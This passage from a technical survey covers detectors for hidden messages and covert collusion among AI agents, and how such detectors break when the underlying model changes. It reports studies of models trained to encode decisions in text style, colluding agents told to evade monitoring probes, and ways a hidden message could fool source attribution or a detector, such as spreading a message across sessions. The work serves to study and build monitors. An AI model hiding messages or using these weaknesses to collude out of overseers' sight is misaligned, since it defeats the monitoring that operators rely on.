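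This conclusion is sound only if rewording removes the code. Anwar and colleagues tested that assumption on six ways of marking nationality in the loan summaries, using a mild paraphraser based on Anthropic's prompt and a more thorough one. Before rewording, the receiver was 100% accurate in every case. The last column gives the gap between the receiver and the trusted model on the original summaries, which the trusted model had not rewritten.

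| Sign of nationality | Accuracy after mild rewording | After thorough rewording | Original gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper-case or lower-case headings | 100% | 61% | 52 points |
| Numbered or dashed lists | 96% | 74% | 34 points |
| "Employment" or "job" | 84% | 38% | 28 points |
| Active or passive sentences | 50% | 52% | 27 points |
| Neutral summary or sceptical memo with invented risks | 100% | 95% | 48 points |
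| Favourable or unfavourable reading of the same facts | 100% | 100% | 28 points |

The mild paraphraser reliably removed only one code. The thorough one weakened all the codes based on format or word choice, but it also damaged the content of about one summary in six. In one case, it changed annual expenses of $18,742 to monthly expenses of $18,742. Neither paraphraser could remove codes based on meaning, since a paraphrase is supposed to preserve meaning.

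Both results of the test are therefore ambiguous. Performance may hold up because the code survived the rewording, or drop because the paraphraser damaged ordinary reasoning. The researchers planted these codes, and codes that arise in training might be easier to disrupt, so the experiment shows that rewording can fail but not how often.

The last row also reveals a weakness in the gap. Whether a biased tone counts as a hidden code can depend on the choice of trusted model. In a separate loan experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained a model to signal the decision through a favourable or unfavourable tone, and found no positive gap. The trusted model there was the untrained version of the same model. It used the tone as a cue and was about 88% accurate, as accurate as the receiver. In the experiment shown in the table, the trusted model had learned from ordinary summaries and scored 72%, which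 produced a gap of 28 points. The experiments differed in other ways, but the choice of trusted model probably explains much of the contrast.

Changing the source model would probably affect rewording tests too, though none of these studies measured this. If a model writes down only crucial steps, one altered number may ruin a chain of thought with no hidden message, whereas a wordier model might repeat the number elsewhere. The operator would need to measure again how much the paraphraser harms each new model's reasoning.

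### Looking for dependence between agents

A trusted model needs the suspect text and a task to test it on. When agents belong to several companies, a monitor may have only their public messages and actions, and no way to run the receiver. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, August 2026) proposes a detector design for this situation, but its results are placeholders, so there are no measurements yet of how well the detector works.

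The main signal is mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

Here X describes an agent's output, Y is an outcome that colluders would want to control, and the sum runs over all combinations of their values. Suppose suppliers' agents bid in a series of auctions. One agent opens its messages with "Dear" or "Hello" equally often, and firms A and B each win half the auctions. If the greeting is unrelated to the winner, the mutual information is zero. If "Dear" always precedes a win for A and "Hello" a win for B, it is 1 bit. If the pattern holds 90% of the time, it is 0.53 bits. The monitor doesn't need to know the code in advance. Real messages have far more features than a greeting, so Ghanem would estimate the mutual information with a neural network.

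The detector would combine this with four other signals:

- **Shuffled identities.** The monitor measures some link between agents and outcomes, then shuffles the agents' names many times and measures it again. If the true names give 18 matches and the shuffled ones average 10 with a standard deviation of 2, the result is 4 standard deviations above average.
- **Unusual wording.** The monitor compares the messages with a model of innocent text for the same context.
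- **Timing.** Agents might signal through the intervals between their messages or the rate of their actions.
- **Tool calls.** They might also signal through the order or content of their requests to software tools.

A classifier would combine the five signals into one score, and the alarm threshold would be set using control episodes without collusion. Ghanem plans to test the detector against colluders that keep changing their code in response to it. Colluders could evade the detector by spreading a message across many sessions, a tactic Ghanem expects current methods to largely miss.

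The wording signal needs a sample of innocent text, so it is vulnerable to source mismatch. Mutual information between the messages and the outcome should be less affected. If a new model makes every agent write "Hello" more often, the greeting still doesn't help predict who will win. But messages and outcomes can also be related for innocent reasons. If one company moves its agents to a better model, those agents may both write differently and win more often, so their style will predict the winner even though nobody has sent a hidden message.

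## Training and adapting detectors for unknown sources

Image analysts can rarely train a detector on the source they face, because their photographs come from strangers who don't say how they processed the images or which ones carry messages. Analysts have tried at least six ways to cope with an unknown source, and each has a possible counterpart for text.

Most of the six assume that the analyst knows the hiding method, but not the key, and can make training examples by hiding practice messages in innocent data. This assumption is reasonable for published schemes but doesn't hold when agents work out a code between themselves, as the pairs in Dineen and colleagues' game did.

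### One detector trained on many sources

The obvious remedy is to train the detector on many sources and hope that it learns something common to all of them. This is also the most successful remedy in the results that Mallet and colleagues pooled from eight studies. Compared with a detector built for one source alone, a mixed detector does slightly worse on that source if it was in the training data and much worse if it was not, so the choice of training sources matters.

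In *Using Set Covering to Generate Databases for Holistic Steganalysis*, Abecidan, Itier and colleagues (2022) looked for a few sources that could represent many. They processed 1,115 raw photographs from one camera model in 243 ways, trained a simple detector on each version, and measured every detector's regret on every other version. An algorithm then picked the source whose detector kept its regret within a chosen limit on the most sources, removed those sources, and repeated until none were left.

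These are the regrets, in percentage points, for five of the 243 sources:

| Trained on | Tested on A | Tested on B | Tested on C | Tested on D | Tested on E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 20 | 12 | 30 | 30 |
| B | 5 | 0 | 6 | 25 | 37 |
| C | 21 | 10 | 0 | 32 | 33 |
| D | 25 | 26 | 20 | 0 | 30 |
| E | 19 | 16 | 29 | 32 | 0 |

If these were the only sources and the limit were 10 points, the algorithm would pick B first, because a detector trained on B also works on A and C. It would then add D and E, which no other detector covers. For the full set of 243 sources, the algorithm needed five at a limit of 10 points, and two of those five covered 94% of the set. At a limit of 2 points, it needed 26.

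The researchers then fine-tuned a neural network on mixtures of the chosen sources. They left out any source that covered fewer than ten others, because these unusual and often difficult sources made the network worse. For comparison, they also trained it on the same number of randomly chosen sources and on all 243. The table gives the regret on four collections. These include the ALASKA images, the combined images from BOSS and a similar contest, BOWS-2, and a set of photographs from Flickr whose processing is unknown.

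| Training sources | The 243 sources | ALASKA | BOSS and BOWS-2 | Flickr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 243 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| Chosen, 6-point limit | 1 | 2 | 8 | 18 |
| Random, same number | 2 | 4 | 7 | 18 |
| Chosen, 8-point limit | 3 | 5 | 13 | 10 |
| Random, same number | 3 | 5 | 7 | 17 |
| Chosen, 10-point limit | 3 | 5 | 10 | 13 |
| Random, same number | 10 | 16 | 9 | 19 |

On Flickr, with the 8-point limit, 11,000 images from well-chosen sources gave a regret of 10 points, while 64,000 images from all 243 sources gave 18. Choosing the right sources can therefore matter more than adding images. But the 8-point selection was the best of five, and two of the others did no better than random sources. On BOSS and BOWS-2, the same selection did clearly worse than random sources. An analyst without labelled Flickr images would not have known which limit to choose.

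For text, a source would be a combination of model, prompt and sampling settings, and an operator could fill in the same kind of regret table. None of the text studies described so far has done this for hidden messages. The closest attempt is Bai and colleagues' general detector, which was trained on two collections of text but still did worse on a third than detectors trained on that third collection. Mixed training has also had inconsistent results for detectors of AI-written text. It worked for every sampling setting in Dubois and colleagues' experiment, but it did not prepare a detector for GPT-5 in Nakajima and Mizuno's.

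Filling in the table also takes a lot of work, since 243 sources require 243 detectors and about 59,000 tests. An operator might avoid most of that work by comparing the sources' word frequencies instead. This comparison predicted losses fairly well for AI-text detectors, but it is unknown whether it would for detectors of hidden messages.

### Identifying the source and using its own detector

The second remedy is to build a separate detector for each source, work out which source an image comes from, and apply the matching detector. If the collection includes the right detector and the analyst picks it, the result is as good as if the analyst had known the source. Mallet and colleagues point out that no collection can cover every source, and that mistakes in identifying the source add to the detectors' own mistakes.

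Abecidan, Itier and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Data Geometry to Mitigate CSM in Steganalysis*, tested several ways of choosing training data. They created 1,000 sources by combining different amounts of noise removal, downsampling and sharpening, and treated each in turn as unknown. The analyst had 500 unlabelled images from the unknown source. In the results below, half of those images carried messages.

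| How the analyst chose the training source | Median regret | Highest regret | Cases with regret above 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, separately for each image | 1.4 | 25 | 8.7% |
| Classifier, majority vote for the whole batch | 8.0 | 26 | 89% |
| Closest average | 1.7 | 26 | 20% |
| Closest distribution | 1.5 | 19 | 8.7% |
| Closest in chordal distance | 0.7 | 16 | 2.0% |

The classifier in the first two rows chose among eight representative sources. One of the eight would always have kept the regret below 5 points, so the majority vote must usually have picked the wrong one.

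The chordal distance, which did best, compares the directions in which two sources vary. An image detector takes thousands of measurements of each image, but the images from one source vary mostly along a smaller number of directions. If θ₁ to θ_k are the angles between the main directions of two sources, the distance is

(sin²θ₁ + sin²θ₂ + … + sin²θ_k) / k

The distance is 0 when the directions coincide and 1 when they are all perpendicular. With one direction each and an angle of 30 degrees between them, it is 0.25. Hiding a message barely changes these directions, so the distance is nearly the same whether the batch is innocent, stego or mixed, whereas the average of a batch depends on how many of its images carry messages. However, the method needs a reasonable number of images. With 100 images instead of 500, between 2.5% and 4.6% of cases had a regret above 5 points, depending on the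 share of stego images. With 10 images, 24% to 45% did.

### How well text reveals its model

A text detector would have to identify a language model instead of a camera. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, found this easy for different companies' models and hard for different settings of the same model. They gave the same prompts to several sources, collected about 10,000 answers from each, and trained a classifier to say which source had written an answer. These are its results on new answers:

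| What the classifier had to distinguish | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek | 97.1% | 20% |
| Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral, small chat versions | 96.3% | 25% |
| The same four without chat training | 87.3% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with and without chat training | 96.8% | 50% |
| Four sizes of Qwen2.5 | 59.8% | 25% |
| Five temperatures of Llama-3.1-8B, from 0 to 1 | 37.9% | 20% |

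Shuffling the words in each answer hardly lowered the accuracy, so most of the evidence was in the models' word choice. When another model rephrased the answers, accuracy stayed above 90%. A classifier trained on one collection of prompts was 88% to 99% accurate on others. Its accuracy levelled off at around 256 tokens, which is longer than many messages between agents.

The poor result for temperature is a problem because a change of temperature can disrupt a detector. Taking a majority vote over more texts may help. The classifier was 59.6% accurate at distinguishing randomly sampled text from text in which the model always chose its most likely token. If it is equally accurate on both kinds and the texts are independent, a majority vote over 101 texts would be right about 97% of the time. Voting only works if the true setting is on the list of candidates, which it usually wasn't in the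 image experiment where voting did so badly.

Attribution also gets harder when the subject and the model version are both new. *Who's Behind the Text?* (2026) describes ATLAS, a system that learns how likely a text would be from each model family and picks the most likely one. With a new version and a new kind of text, it was right 74% of the time, 9 percentage points better than the best alternative. An operator using it to choose a detector would therefore pick the wrong family about one time in four. *kNNProxy* (2026) reports 84%, but for choosing among four older models on a kind of text the method had already seen.

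Researchers have also tried to attribute text without training a classifier. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) uses the candidate models' token probabilities, so it requires access to their weights. *Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models* (2025) tests whether most samples in a set come from a particular model. For an operator with a batch of messages, this is more suitable than a verdict on each message, although the paper evaluated the method on computer code.

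#### Models that are not on the list

An ordinary classifier has to choose one of the sources it knows, even when none of them is right. The analyst can set a minimum confidence and treat the source of anything below it as unknown. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026) tested this on 27 image generators, training on 17 and leaving out 10 in each of five random splits. Confidence distinguished images made by known generators from those made by unknown ones with an AUROC of 0.90.

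Fine-tuned versions of a known program were the hardest for the classifier to recognise as unknown. It also confidently misidentified images from three programs, including Midjourney 6 when it had been trained on Midjourney 7. If the same is true of text, the classifier will have the most trouble with a new version of a model it was trained on or a company's own fine-tuned copy. Switching to one of these is also the most common change an operator makes. A wrong name does no harm if the older version's detector still works, but the results for GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer show that it may not.

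#### When the message changes the apparent source

Identifying the source from the text can also go wrong because a hidden message can make one source look like another. Suppose Hydari and Iqbal's customer-support agent runs at a temperature of 1 and hides a message with Huffman coding, so that in 80 choices it takes its four options 40, 20, 10 and 10 times. These counts are about 10,000 times as likely at a temperature of 2 as at a temperature of 1, so a program that inferred the temperature from the text would pick 2. The z-score, which compares the text with honest sampling, would then be about −0.2 instead of −4.8, and the message would go undetected.

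A company that runs its own agents can avoid this by reading the model and settings from its logs. A third party without those logs needs attribution, so a sender could fool it in this way. None of these studies combined attribution with a set of hidden-message detectors, so nobody knows how often the combination would fail.

### Adapting to unlabelled data

If no existing detector suits the new source, the analyst can use unlabelled images from it to adapt the training data. In a 2023 study, Abecidan and colleagues started from raw photographs and repeatedly adjusted the processing to reduce the chordal distance to the target. In 30,000 difficult cases, where the regret had been above 20 points, the method reduced it to 5 points or less 88% of the time. However, their software could always reproduce the target's true processing exactly.

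*Blind Data Adaptation to tackle Covariate Shift in Operational Steganalysis* (Abecidan, Itier and colleagues, 2024) uses a more realistic test and introduces a method called TADA. TADA learns a small filter that makes the noise in processed raw photographs resemble the noise in the target images. The analyst then hides messages in the filtered photographs and trains a detector on them. The target images were taken by three Flickr users with a Sony, a Nikon and a Canon camera. The table gives each detector's accuracy on equal numbers of covers and stego images, after adapting to 500 innocent images.

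| Method | Sony | Nikon | Canon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched detector | 92% | 79% | 81% |
| No adaptation | 54% | 64% | 50% |
| Mixture of eight sources | 61% | 70% | 52% |
| Closest of the eight in chordal distance | 57% | 75% | 51% |
| CORAL | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| TADA | 74% | 62% | 56% |

TADA recovered about half of the loss on the Sony images but little on the Canon images, and it made the detector slightly worse on the Nikon images. When half of the 500 unlabelled Sony images carried messages, the detector's accuracy on that camera was 68% instead of 74%. The researchers suggest that the Nikon and Canon users processed their photographs in several ways, which a single filter can't imitate.

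The chordal distance had a regret of 35 points on the Sony and 30 on the Canon, far worse than in the laboratory, where its regret rarely exceeded 5 points on targets from the researchers' own 1,000 sources. This may be partly because there were only eight sources to choose from this time. Even so, a remedy can look nearly perfect on sources produced by one piece of software and then fail on real ones.

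#### How alignment can erase the message

Feature alignment transforms a detector's measurements so that two sources have the same statistics. CORAL, a common method, adjusts the training measurements so that their variances and covariances match the target's. In the 2024 study, CORAL reduced the detector's accuracy to chance on every target, possibly because 500 images are too few to estimate the covariances of 8,000 measurements.

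Alignment can go wrong even with unlimited data, because it doesn't distinguish changes caused by the source from changes caused by a message. Suppose a detector gives covers from the old source a score of 0 and stego texts a score of 1. Its training data contained equal numbers of each, so the average score was 0.5, which is also the alarm threshold. A new model adds 3 to every score. The operator, who doesn't know this, shifts the new scores until their average is 0.5 again.

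| New batch | Average before | Shift | Covers afterwards | Stego texts afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half stego | 3.5 | −3.0 | 0 | 1 |
| All innocent | 3.0 | −2.5 | 0.5 | none |
| All stego | 4.0 | −3.5 | none | 0.5 |

Alignment works perfectly on the first batch, which has the same share of stego texts as the training data. The other two batches become indistinguishable because the shift removes the only difference between them. Real agent traffic is almost all innocent, so it is much closer to the second batch than to the first. The operator could train on mostly innocent data, but would need to know roughly how much of the new traffic carries hidden messages.

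One popular method of adapting a neural network detector trains it to produce measurements from which a second network cannot predict whether an item came from the old source or the new one. If half of the old items carry messages and almost none of the new ones do, any measurement that reveals a message also helps to distinguish the sources, so the training pushes the detector to discard the measurements it needs to find messages.

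Balanced data doesn't guarantee success either. Abecidan and colleagues (2024) note that the two sources' statistics can match even when one source's covers are aligned with the other's stego images. The detector then flags innocent images and passes those that carry hidden messages. Formal proofs also show that adaptation can fail.

#### Adaptation in text

Researchers have tried adapting text detectors to new collections of writing, but not to new language models. SANet, which Xue and colleagues published in 2024, learns measurements meant to stay the same across collections, but it did no better than an unadapted detector in Lei and colleagues' comparison. In Luo and colleagues' method, the detector labels the new texts itself and then trains on these pseudo-labels. This can help if the first labels are mostly right, but a detector whose accuracy has fallen to chance would be training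 on noise. Yan and colleagues list a method based on transductive learning, in which the detector adapts to the same texts it has to judge.

The nearest equivalent of TADA for text would be to adjust an available model's prompt and temperature until its output resembled the unlabelled messages. The operator would then hide practice messages in that output and train on the result. TADA relies on properties of image noise that hidden messages barely affect. Word frequencies are a poor substitute because a careless sender changes them when hiding a message. In the customer-support example, the operator would set the temperature to about 2 and mistake the effects of the hidden message for the agent's normal style.

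### Embedding a second message

An analyst who knows the hiding method can hide further messages in the suspect images and see how the detector responds. Lerch-Hostalot and Megías (2019), in *Detection of Classifier Inconsistencies in Image Steganalysis*, used this to check whether a detector was working. They trained one detector to separate covers from stego images and another to separate stego images from "double stego" images, which carry a second message on top of the first.

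The analyst hides a new message in every suspect image and gives both versions to both detectors. If the first detector labels the original a cover, the second should label the new version stego. If the first labels the original stego, the second should label the new version double stego. The second detector should never label an original double stego, and the first should never label a new version a cover. Lerch-Hostalot and Megías count an image as inconsistent if its labels break any of these rules.

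They assume that a detector guesses on images it can't handle and gets about half of them right. The predicted error is then

number of inconsistent images / (2 × number of images)

This needs no labels. The table shows how well it worked for detectors trained on BOSS images, with messages hidden by the HILL method at 0.4 bits per pixel.

| Test images | Share with messages | Actual error | Predicted error |
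|---|---|---|---|
| BOSS | half | 24.4% | 24.1% |
| BOWS-2 | half | 45.3% | 43.7% |
| BOWS-2 | none | 89.2% | 39.5% |
| BOWS-2 | all | 1.4% | 47.8% |
| ALASKA | half | 48.1% | 47.5% |

When half of the images carried messages, the predicted error was accurate even under severe mismatch. On the two uneven BOWS-2 batches, it differed from the actual error but was more informative. The detector labelled nearly every BOWS-2 image as stego, so it was almost always right on the batch where every image carried a message. It was still useless as a detector, as the predicted error of 48% correctly indicated.

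The method can also miss a large rise in false alarms. With LSB matching, an older hiding method, the false-alarm rate on innocent images rose from 8.8% on BOSS to 21% on BOWS-2. The predicted error rose only from 7.8% to 8.4%, so an operator whose traffic is nearly all innocent would have had almost no warning of the increase.

The prediction also depends on knowing the payload. When the analyst assumed 0.2 bits per pixel and the true payload was 0.4, the method predicted an error of 42% instead of the actual 28.5%. When the analyst assumed 0.6, it predicted 18% instead of 28.2%. The second mistake is worse because it makes the detector look more reliable than it is.

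#### When to abstain

A high predicted error is a good reason to stop using the detector on that source. When inconsistencies are common, the operator should abstain on the whole batch, not just on the inconsistent images. Abstaining only on the inconsistent images lowered the error on BOSS images from 24.4% to 15.6%, but left nearly half of them without an answer. On BOWS-2 images, it left only 127 of 1,000, and the detector was wrong on 71% of those. These were mostly innocent images that both detectors misjudged in a consistent way.

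This remedy is hard to transfer to text. It suits methods that hide a message by editing a finished text, for example by choosing between "can" and "is able to". But when the message steers a language model as it writes, a second message can't be added to the finished text, and generating a new text changes everything else. None of the text studies described so far has tried this remedy.

The two wordings also show why the method might fail. Suppose a model normally writes "is able" 20% of the time, and a sender replaces half of the choices with coin flips. The share rises to 35%, and a second message raises it to 42.5%. The operator then switches to a model that writes "is able" 35% of the time with no hidden message. The first detector labels its text stego. After the operator hides a message in that text, the share is 42.5%, and the second detector labels it double stego. These labels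 break none of the method's rules, so the method accepts a wrong answer. A model that wrote "is able" 50% of the time would break a rule, because the second detector would label its original text double stego. The method can therefore catch a new source with an extreme word frequency but miss one whose frequency matches that of text with a hidden message.

### Comparing senders with each other

In the early 2010s, Ker and Pevný compared people's images with each other instead of with training data. Given many people who each send many images, they looked for the person whose images differ most from everyone else's. One way to measure the difference between two people's images is to take the average distance between one person's images and the other's, then subtract the average distance within each person's own. The analyst needs neither labelled examples nor knowledge of the hiding method.

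Comparing agents with one another could cope well with a change of model. Suppose ten agents move to a new model that chooses "is able" over the alternative 40% of the time, and one of them hides messages in these choices, which makes each one a coin flip. After 1,000 choices each, nine agents have shares close to 40% and the tenth is at about 50%, more than six standard deviations away. The operator can spot the tenth agent without knowing that 40% is normal for the new model, whereas an alarm set for the old model's 20% would have flagged all ten.

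The comparison fails if every agent runs the same compromised model. If the model has learned in training to hide messages, all ten agents are at 50% and none stands out. If nine of the ten were hiding messages, the honest agent would look like the suspect. Mallet and colleagues report that for images, the approach avoids source mismatch provided each sender uses a different source. They doubt an analyst could know this in practice. Companies often run many copies of one model, so agents commonly don't meet that condition.

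An operator could add a few agents that run a different company's model, but these would stand out even if they sent no covert messages. So might an agent with an unusual task or a longer conversation history. Comparing agents with each other is therefore most useful when they do similar work with the same settings and the operator suspects a few of them rather than the model they run.

Rose and colleagues' Deception Split already compares agents within a group, using language models' activations, but it needs a trained probe to produce the scores. Ghanem's untested plan to shuffle agents' names is conceptually closer to Ker and Pevný's approach.

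### Training for the worst source

Ordinary training on a mixture of sources minimises the average error, so a detector can do badly on one source if it does well on the others. Šepák, Adam and Pevný (2022) formalised source mismatch as a robust optimisation problem, in which training aims for the best worst-case result. This makes sense if the sender can choose the source. Mallet and colleagues compare that situation to a modified game of rock-paper-scissors in which the analyst wins if both players make the same choice and the sender wins otherwise.

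What counts as the worst case makes a large difference. In this made-up example, three detectors have the following errors on text from three models:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average error | Highest error | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched detectors | 5% | 10% | 40% | 18.3% | 40% | 0 |
| Detector 1 | 8% | 14% | 46% | 22.7% | 46% | 6 points |
| Detector 2 | 20% | 22% | 41% | 27.7% | 41% | 15 points |
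| Detector 3 | 5% | 11% | 50% | 22.0% | 50% | 10 points |

Detector 3 has the lowest average error, but it does no better than guessing on Model C. Detector 2 has the lowest worst-case error, but it gives up a lot of accuracy on the two easier models to gain a little on C, where even a matched detector does badly. Detector 1 has the lowest worst-case regret and is probably the best choice for most operators. If θ stands for the detector and s for the source, it is the one that solves

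min over θ of max over s of (error of θ on s − matched error on s)

The difference would matter even more if one model's agents used a distribution-preserving scheme. The highest error would then be at least 50% whatever the operator did, so minimising it would give no guidance. Minimising regret would let training concentrate on the sources where detection is possible.

Minimising the worst-case regret requires a matched detector, and so labelled data, for every source in the set. It also does not protect against a source outside the set. An operator could include every model and setting the company currently uses, plus a few it might adopt, but the next model could still differ from all of them. None of the text studies described here has trained a hidden-message detector this way.

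The six remedies differ most in what an operator must know about the new source, as the table shows. "Hiding method" means the operator must also be able to produce stego examples.

| Remedy | What the operator must know about the new source | Hiding method needed? | Tried on text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on many sources | nothing, but the training set must contain similar sources | yes | partly, with mixed collections |
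| Identify the source | enough text or logs to identify it, and it must be on the list | yes | attribution only |
| Adapt to unlabelled data | a sample of its output, and roughly what share carries messages | yes | yes, between collections |
| Embed a second message | a batch of suspect items that can take another message | yes, and the payload | no |
| Compare senders | nothing, but most senders must be honest and otherwise alike | no | on activations, with a trained probe |
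| Train for the worst source | that it resembles some source in the training set | yes | no |

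## Setting the alarm threshold and keeping it valid after a model change

All six remedies aim to improve the detector's scores. The operator also has to choose the score that triggers the alarm, usually using honest text from the current model. A model change can make that threshold useless without changing the AUROC, as in the earlier example where a new model added 40 points to every score.

### Good ranking with a bad threshold

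Rose and colleagues cite a follow-up study of their NARCBench probes, in which Das and colleagues tested colluding agents that knew a monitor was watching. The probes ranked agents nearly as well as before, but at a fixed threshold they could catch a much smaller share of the collusion.

*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) reports a similar test on groups of Qwen3-14B agents. The probe caught 87% of collusion attempts under normal conditions, 71% when the agents knew about the monitor, and 55% when the colluders were also told to evade it. False alarms also fell almost to zero. Most of the drop in detection came from a downward shift in all the scores, and resetting the threshold recovered much of it.

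Other changes raised the false-alarm rate. In each row below, Mohsin and Rahman had set the threshold to give a 1% rate under the original conditions.

| What changed | AUROC | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Task, from committee votes to code review | 0.994 | 2.5% |
| Task, from code review to committee votes | 0.966 | 4.0% |
| Prompts, same model | 0.993 | 28% |
| Prompts, and model fine-tuned on honest replies | 0.995 | 21% |

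The last two rows come from an experiment in which the researchers trained some agents to collude, so that no prompt had to mention collusion. In these rows, the AUROC is for single agents and the false-alarm rate is for whole groups. The unmodified model had the higher false-alarm rate, so the new prompts probably caused most of the false alarms. An operator who changes the prompts but keeps the model therefore also needs to check the threshold.

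A new threshold doesn't help if the probe detects something other than collusion. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that were told to collude but refused. Their strongest probe separated colluders from refusers perfectly, but its AUROC fell to 0.61 when they removed the instruction from the agents' context. A probe trained with the NARCBench method couldn't separate the two groups at all. These results support the suspicion that such probes mostly detect the instruction.

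### A million messages a day

Suppose a company's agents send a million messages a day, ten of them covert, and the detector catches half of those. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it produces about 1,000 false alarms a day and five true ones. If switching the agents to a new model increases the rate to 1%, it produces about 10,000 false alarms a day.

A fairly small change in the scores can multiply false alarms tenfold. If honest scores follow a bell curve, the threshold for a 0.1% false alarm rate is 3.09 standard deviations above their average, and the threshold for 1% is 2.33 above. A new model that raises every score by 0.76 standard deviations therefore raises the false alarm rate from 0.1% to 1%. The table assumes that the scores of covert messages have the same spread and shift by the same amount.

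| Shift in all scores | False alarms a day | Covert messages caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 5 of 10 | 0.986 |
| Up by 0.76 | 10,000 | about 8 of 10 | 0.986 |
| Down by 0.76 | 58 | about 2 of 10 | 0.986 |

In the last row, about one alarm in 27 is real instead of one in 200, but the detector misses eight covert messages out of ten.

Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), made the same kind of calculation for break-ins on a computer network. If r is the share of messages that are covert, d the share of those that the detector catches, and f the false-alarm rate, then the share of alarms that are real is

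r d / (r d + (1 − r) f)

When r is tiny, f matters much more than d. Catching all ten covert messages instead of five would raise the share of real alarms only from 0.5% to 1%. If the detector caught five, it could raise only five false alarms in a million messages for half of its alarms to be real. In Axelsson's network, which had a million log records and two break-ins a day, even a detector that caught every break-in needed a false-alarm rate of 0.001% for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson expected, based on studies of industrial control rooms, that most operators would stop trusting a system once half of its alarms were false.

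### Resetting the threshold

Recalibration leaves the detector as it is and changes only the threshold. It takes honest text from the new model but, until the last step, no examples of hidden messages:

1. Run the new model with the prompts, tools and sampling settings it will have in use, but with no partner to receive a hidden message, and collect what it writes.
2. Divide the conversations at random into a calibration set and a test set.
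3. Score the calibration set and put the threshold where only the permitted share of messages exceeds it.
4. Count the alarms on the test set.
5. Hide practice messages in further text from the new model and measure how many the detector catches.

For the third step, many researchers use conformal prediction, a family of methods that give any detector's score a guaranteed error rate. The version in Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, compares a new message's score s with the scores of n calibration messages:

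p = (1 + number of calibration messages scoring at least s) / (n + 1)

The alarm goes off if p is no higher than the permitted false-alarm rate. With 3,000 calibration messages and a permitted rate of 0.1%, this happens when at most two of them score as high as the new message or higher. With fewer than 999 calibration messages, p can never be low enough to set off the alarm at that rate. The guarantee on the false-alarm rate holds for any score distribution, provided later honest messages come from the same source as the calibration messages. It is an average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can give a higher rate.

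The fourth step needs separate messages because a threshold meets its target by construction on the texts used to set it (te Lintelo, Wu and Picek, 2026, *WoE Wrote It?*). The size of the test set can be calculated with a rule from medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, advised surgeons that if a complication hasn't occurred in n operations, the upper 95% confidence limit on its probability is about 3/n. To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is at most 0.1%, the operator needs about 3,000 clean texts with no alarm. If the true rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no alarm in 3,000 texts would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%.

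This test is hard to pass. A detector with a true false alarm rate of exactly 0.1% will raise three false alarms on average in 3,000 texts, and from three we can conclude only that the rate is below about 0.26%. Even with a true rate of 0.01%, about one test in four will produce a false alarm. The operator can set a stricter threshold and miss more covert messages, or collect more text. *IdeaLens* (2026), which describes a detector of AI-generated ideas in writing, sets a threshold only where it expects at least 25 false alarms in the calibration data. For a rate of 0.1%, that takes 25,000 texts. Messages from the same conversation also resemble each other, so 3,000 messages from 30 conversations give much less information about the false alarm rate than 3,000 from separate conversations.

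The last step matters because a detector can have the correct false-alarm rate and still miss many covert messages. If the scores of covert and honest messages overlap more under the new model, keeping false alarms at 0.1% means missing more covert messages. To avoid this, the operator must adapt or retrain the detector.

### Which honest messages to collect

A threshold that works well on average can still produce far too many false alarms on one kind of message. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) applied a detector of AI-written text with a threshold set for 1% false alarms on benchmark texts. On real web pages that should have contained no AI text, the false alarm rate was 4.5% for English-only pages and 28.5% for bilingual pages. The false alarms clustered on particular websites, probably because the detector reacted to page templates. Agents' messages often follow templates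 too, so one new report format could set off thousands of false alarms.

Message length also affects the false alarm rate. In *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026), a threshold set for 5% false alarms on 200-token texts gave 29% on 10-token texts with Binoculars, the perplexity-based detector, and 1% with a simpler detector based on log-likelihood. Setting a separate threshold for each length brought the average back to 5%. An operator whose new model writes shorter messages could also set thresholds by length, but would need a separate calibration sample for each group of messages.

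When the operator can't tell which group a message belongs to, one threshold has to cover every group. Te Lintelo and colleagues had this problem with a watermark, a deliberate bias in a model's word choice that lets the owner recognise its text. Their detector counts favoured words and subtracts the number the unwatermarked model would have produced, much like the z-score described earlier. They first set the threshold using only text from the unwatermarked model, so that 1% of it would raise a false alarm. For the open model OLMoE, the detector then flagged 4.1% of texts by another model family, 4.5% by an innocently fine-tuned version of OLMoE, and 4.7% by humans.

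All these groups had average scores close to zero, but the other groups' scores were more spread out, with standard deviations of 1.0 to 1.3 instead of about 0.9. If the scores follow bell curves, an increase from 0.9 to 1.2 turns a 1% false-alarm rate into 4%, and a 0.1% rate into 1%. Checking that a new model's average score hasn't moved is therefore not enough.

Te Lintelo and colleagues solved the problem by calculating a threshold for each group and using the highest. On new texts, the average false-alarm rate for each of the other three groups was then between 0.4% and 1.3%, while detection fell modestly. An operator could prepare for a model change the same way, by including several other models and fine-tuned versions in the calibration data, but the next model may still score higher than all of them.

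Mohsin and Rahman found a similar problem with prompts: a conformal threshold missed its target false-alarm rate when the agents' instructions were worded in a way the probe hadn't seen in training. They fixed this by calibrating on another wording that was also absent from the training data, so that the calibration scores shifted in the same way. The false-alarm rate was then 1.0% against a target of 1%, and the probe still caught 86% of attempts.

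### When the honest sample contains hidden messages

Recalibration treats everything the new model writes in the sample as normal. Bashari and colleagues prove that if the sample contains cases the detector should catch, and these tend to score higher than honest ones, the false-alarm rate stays below its target but the detector catches fewer such cases.

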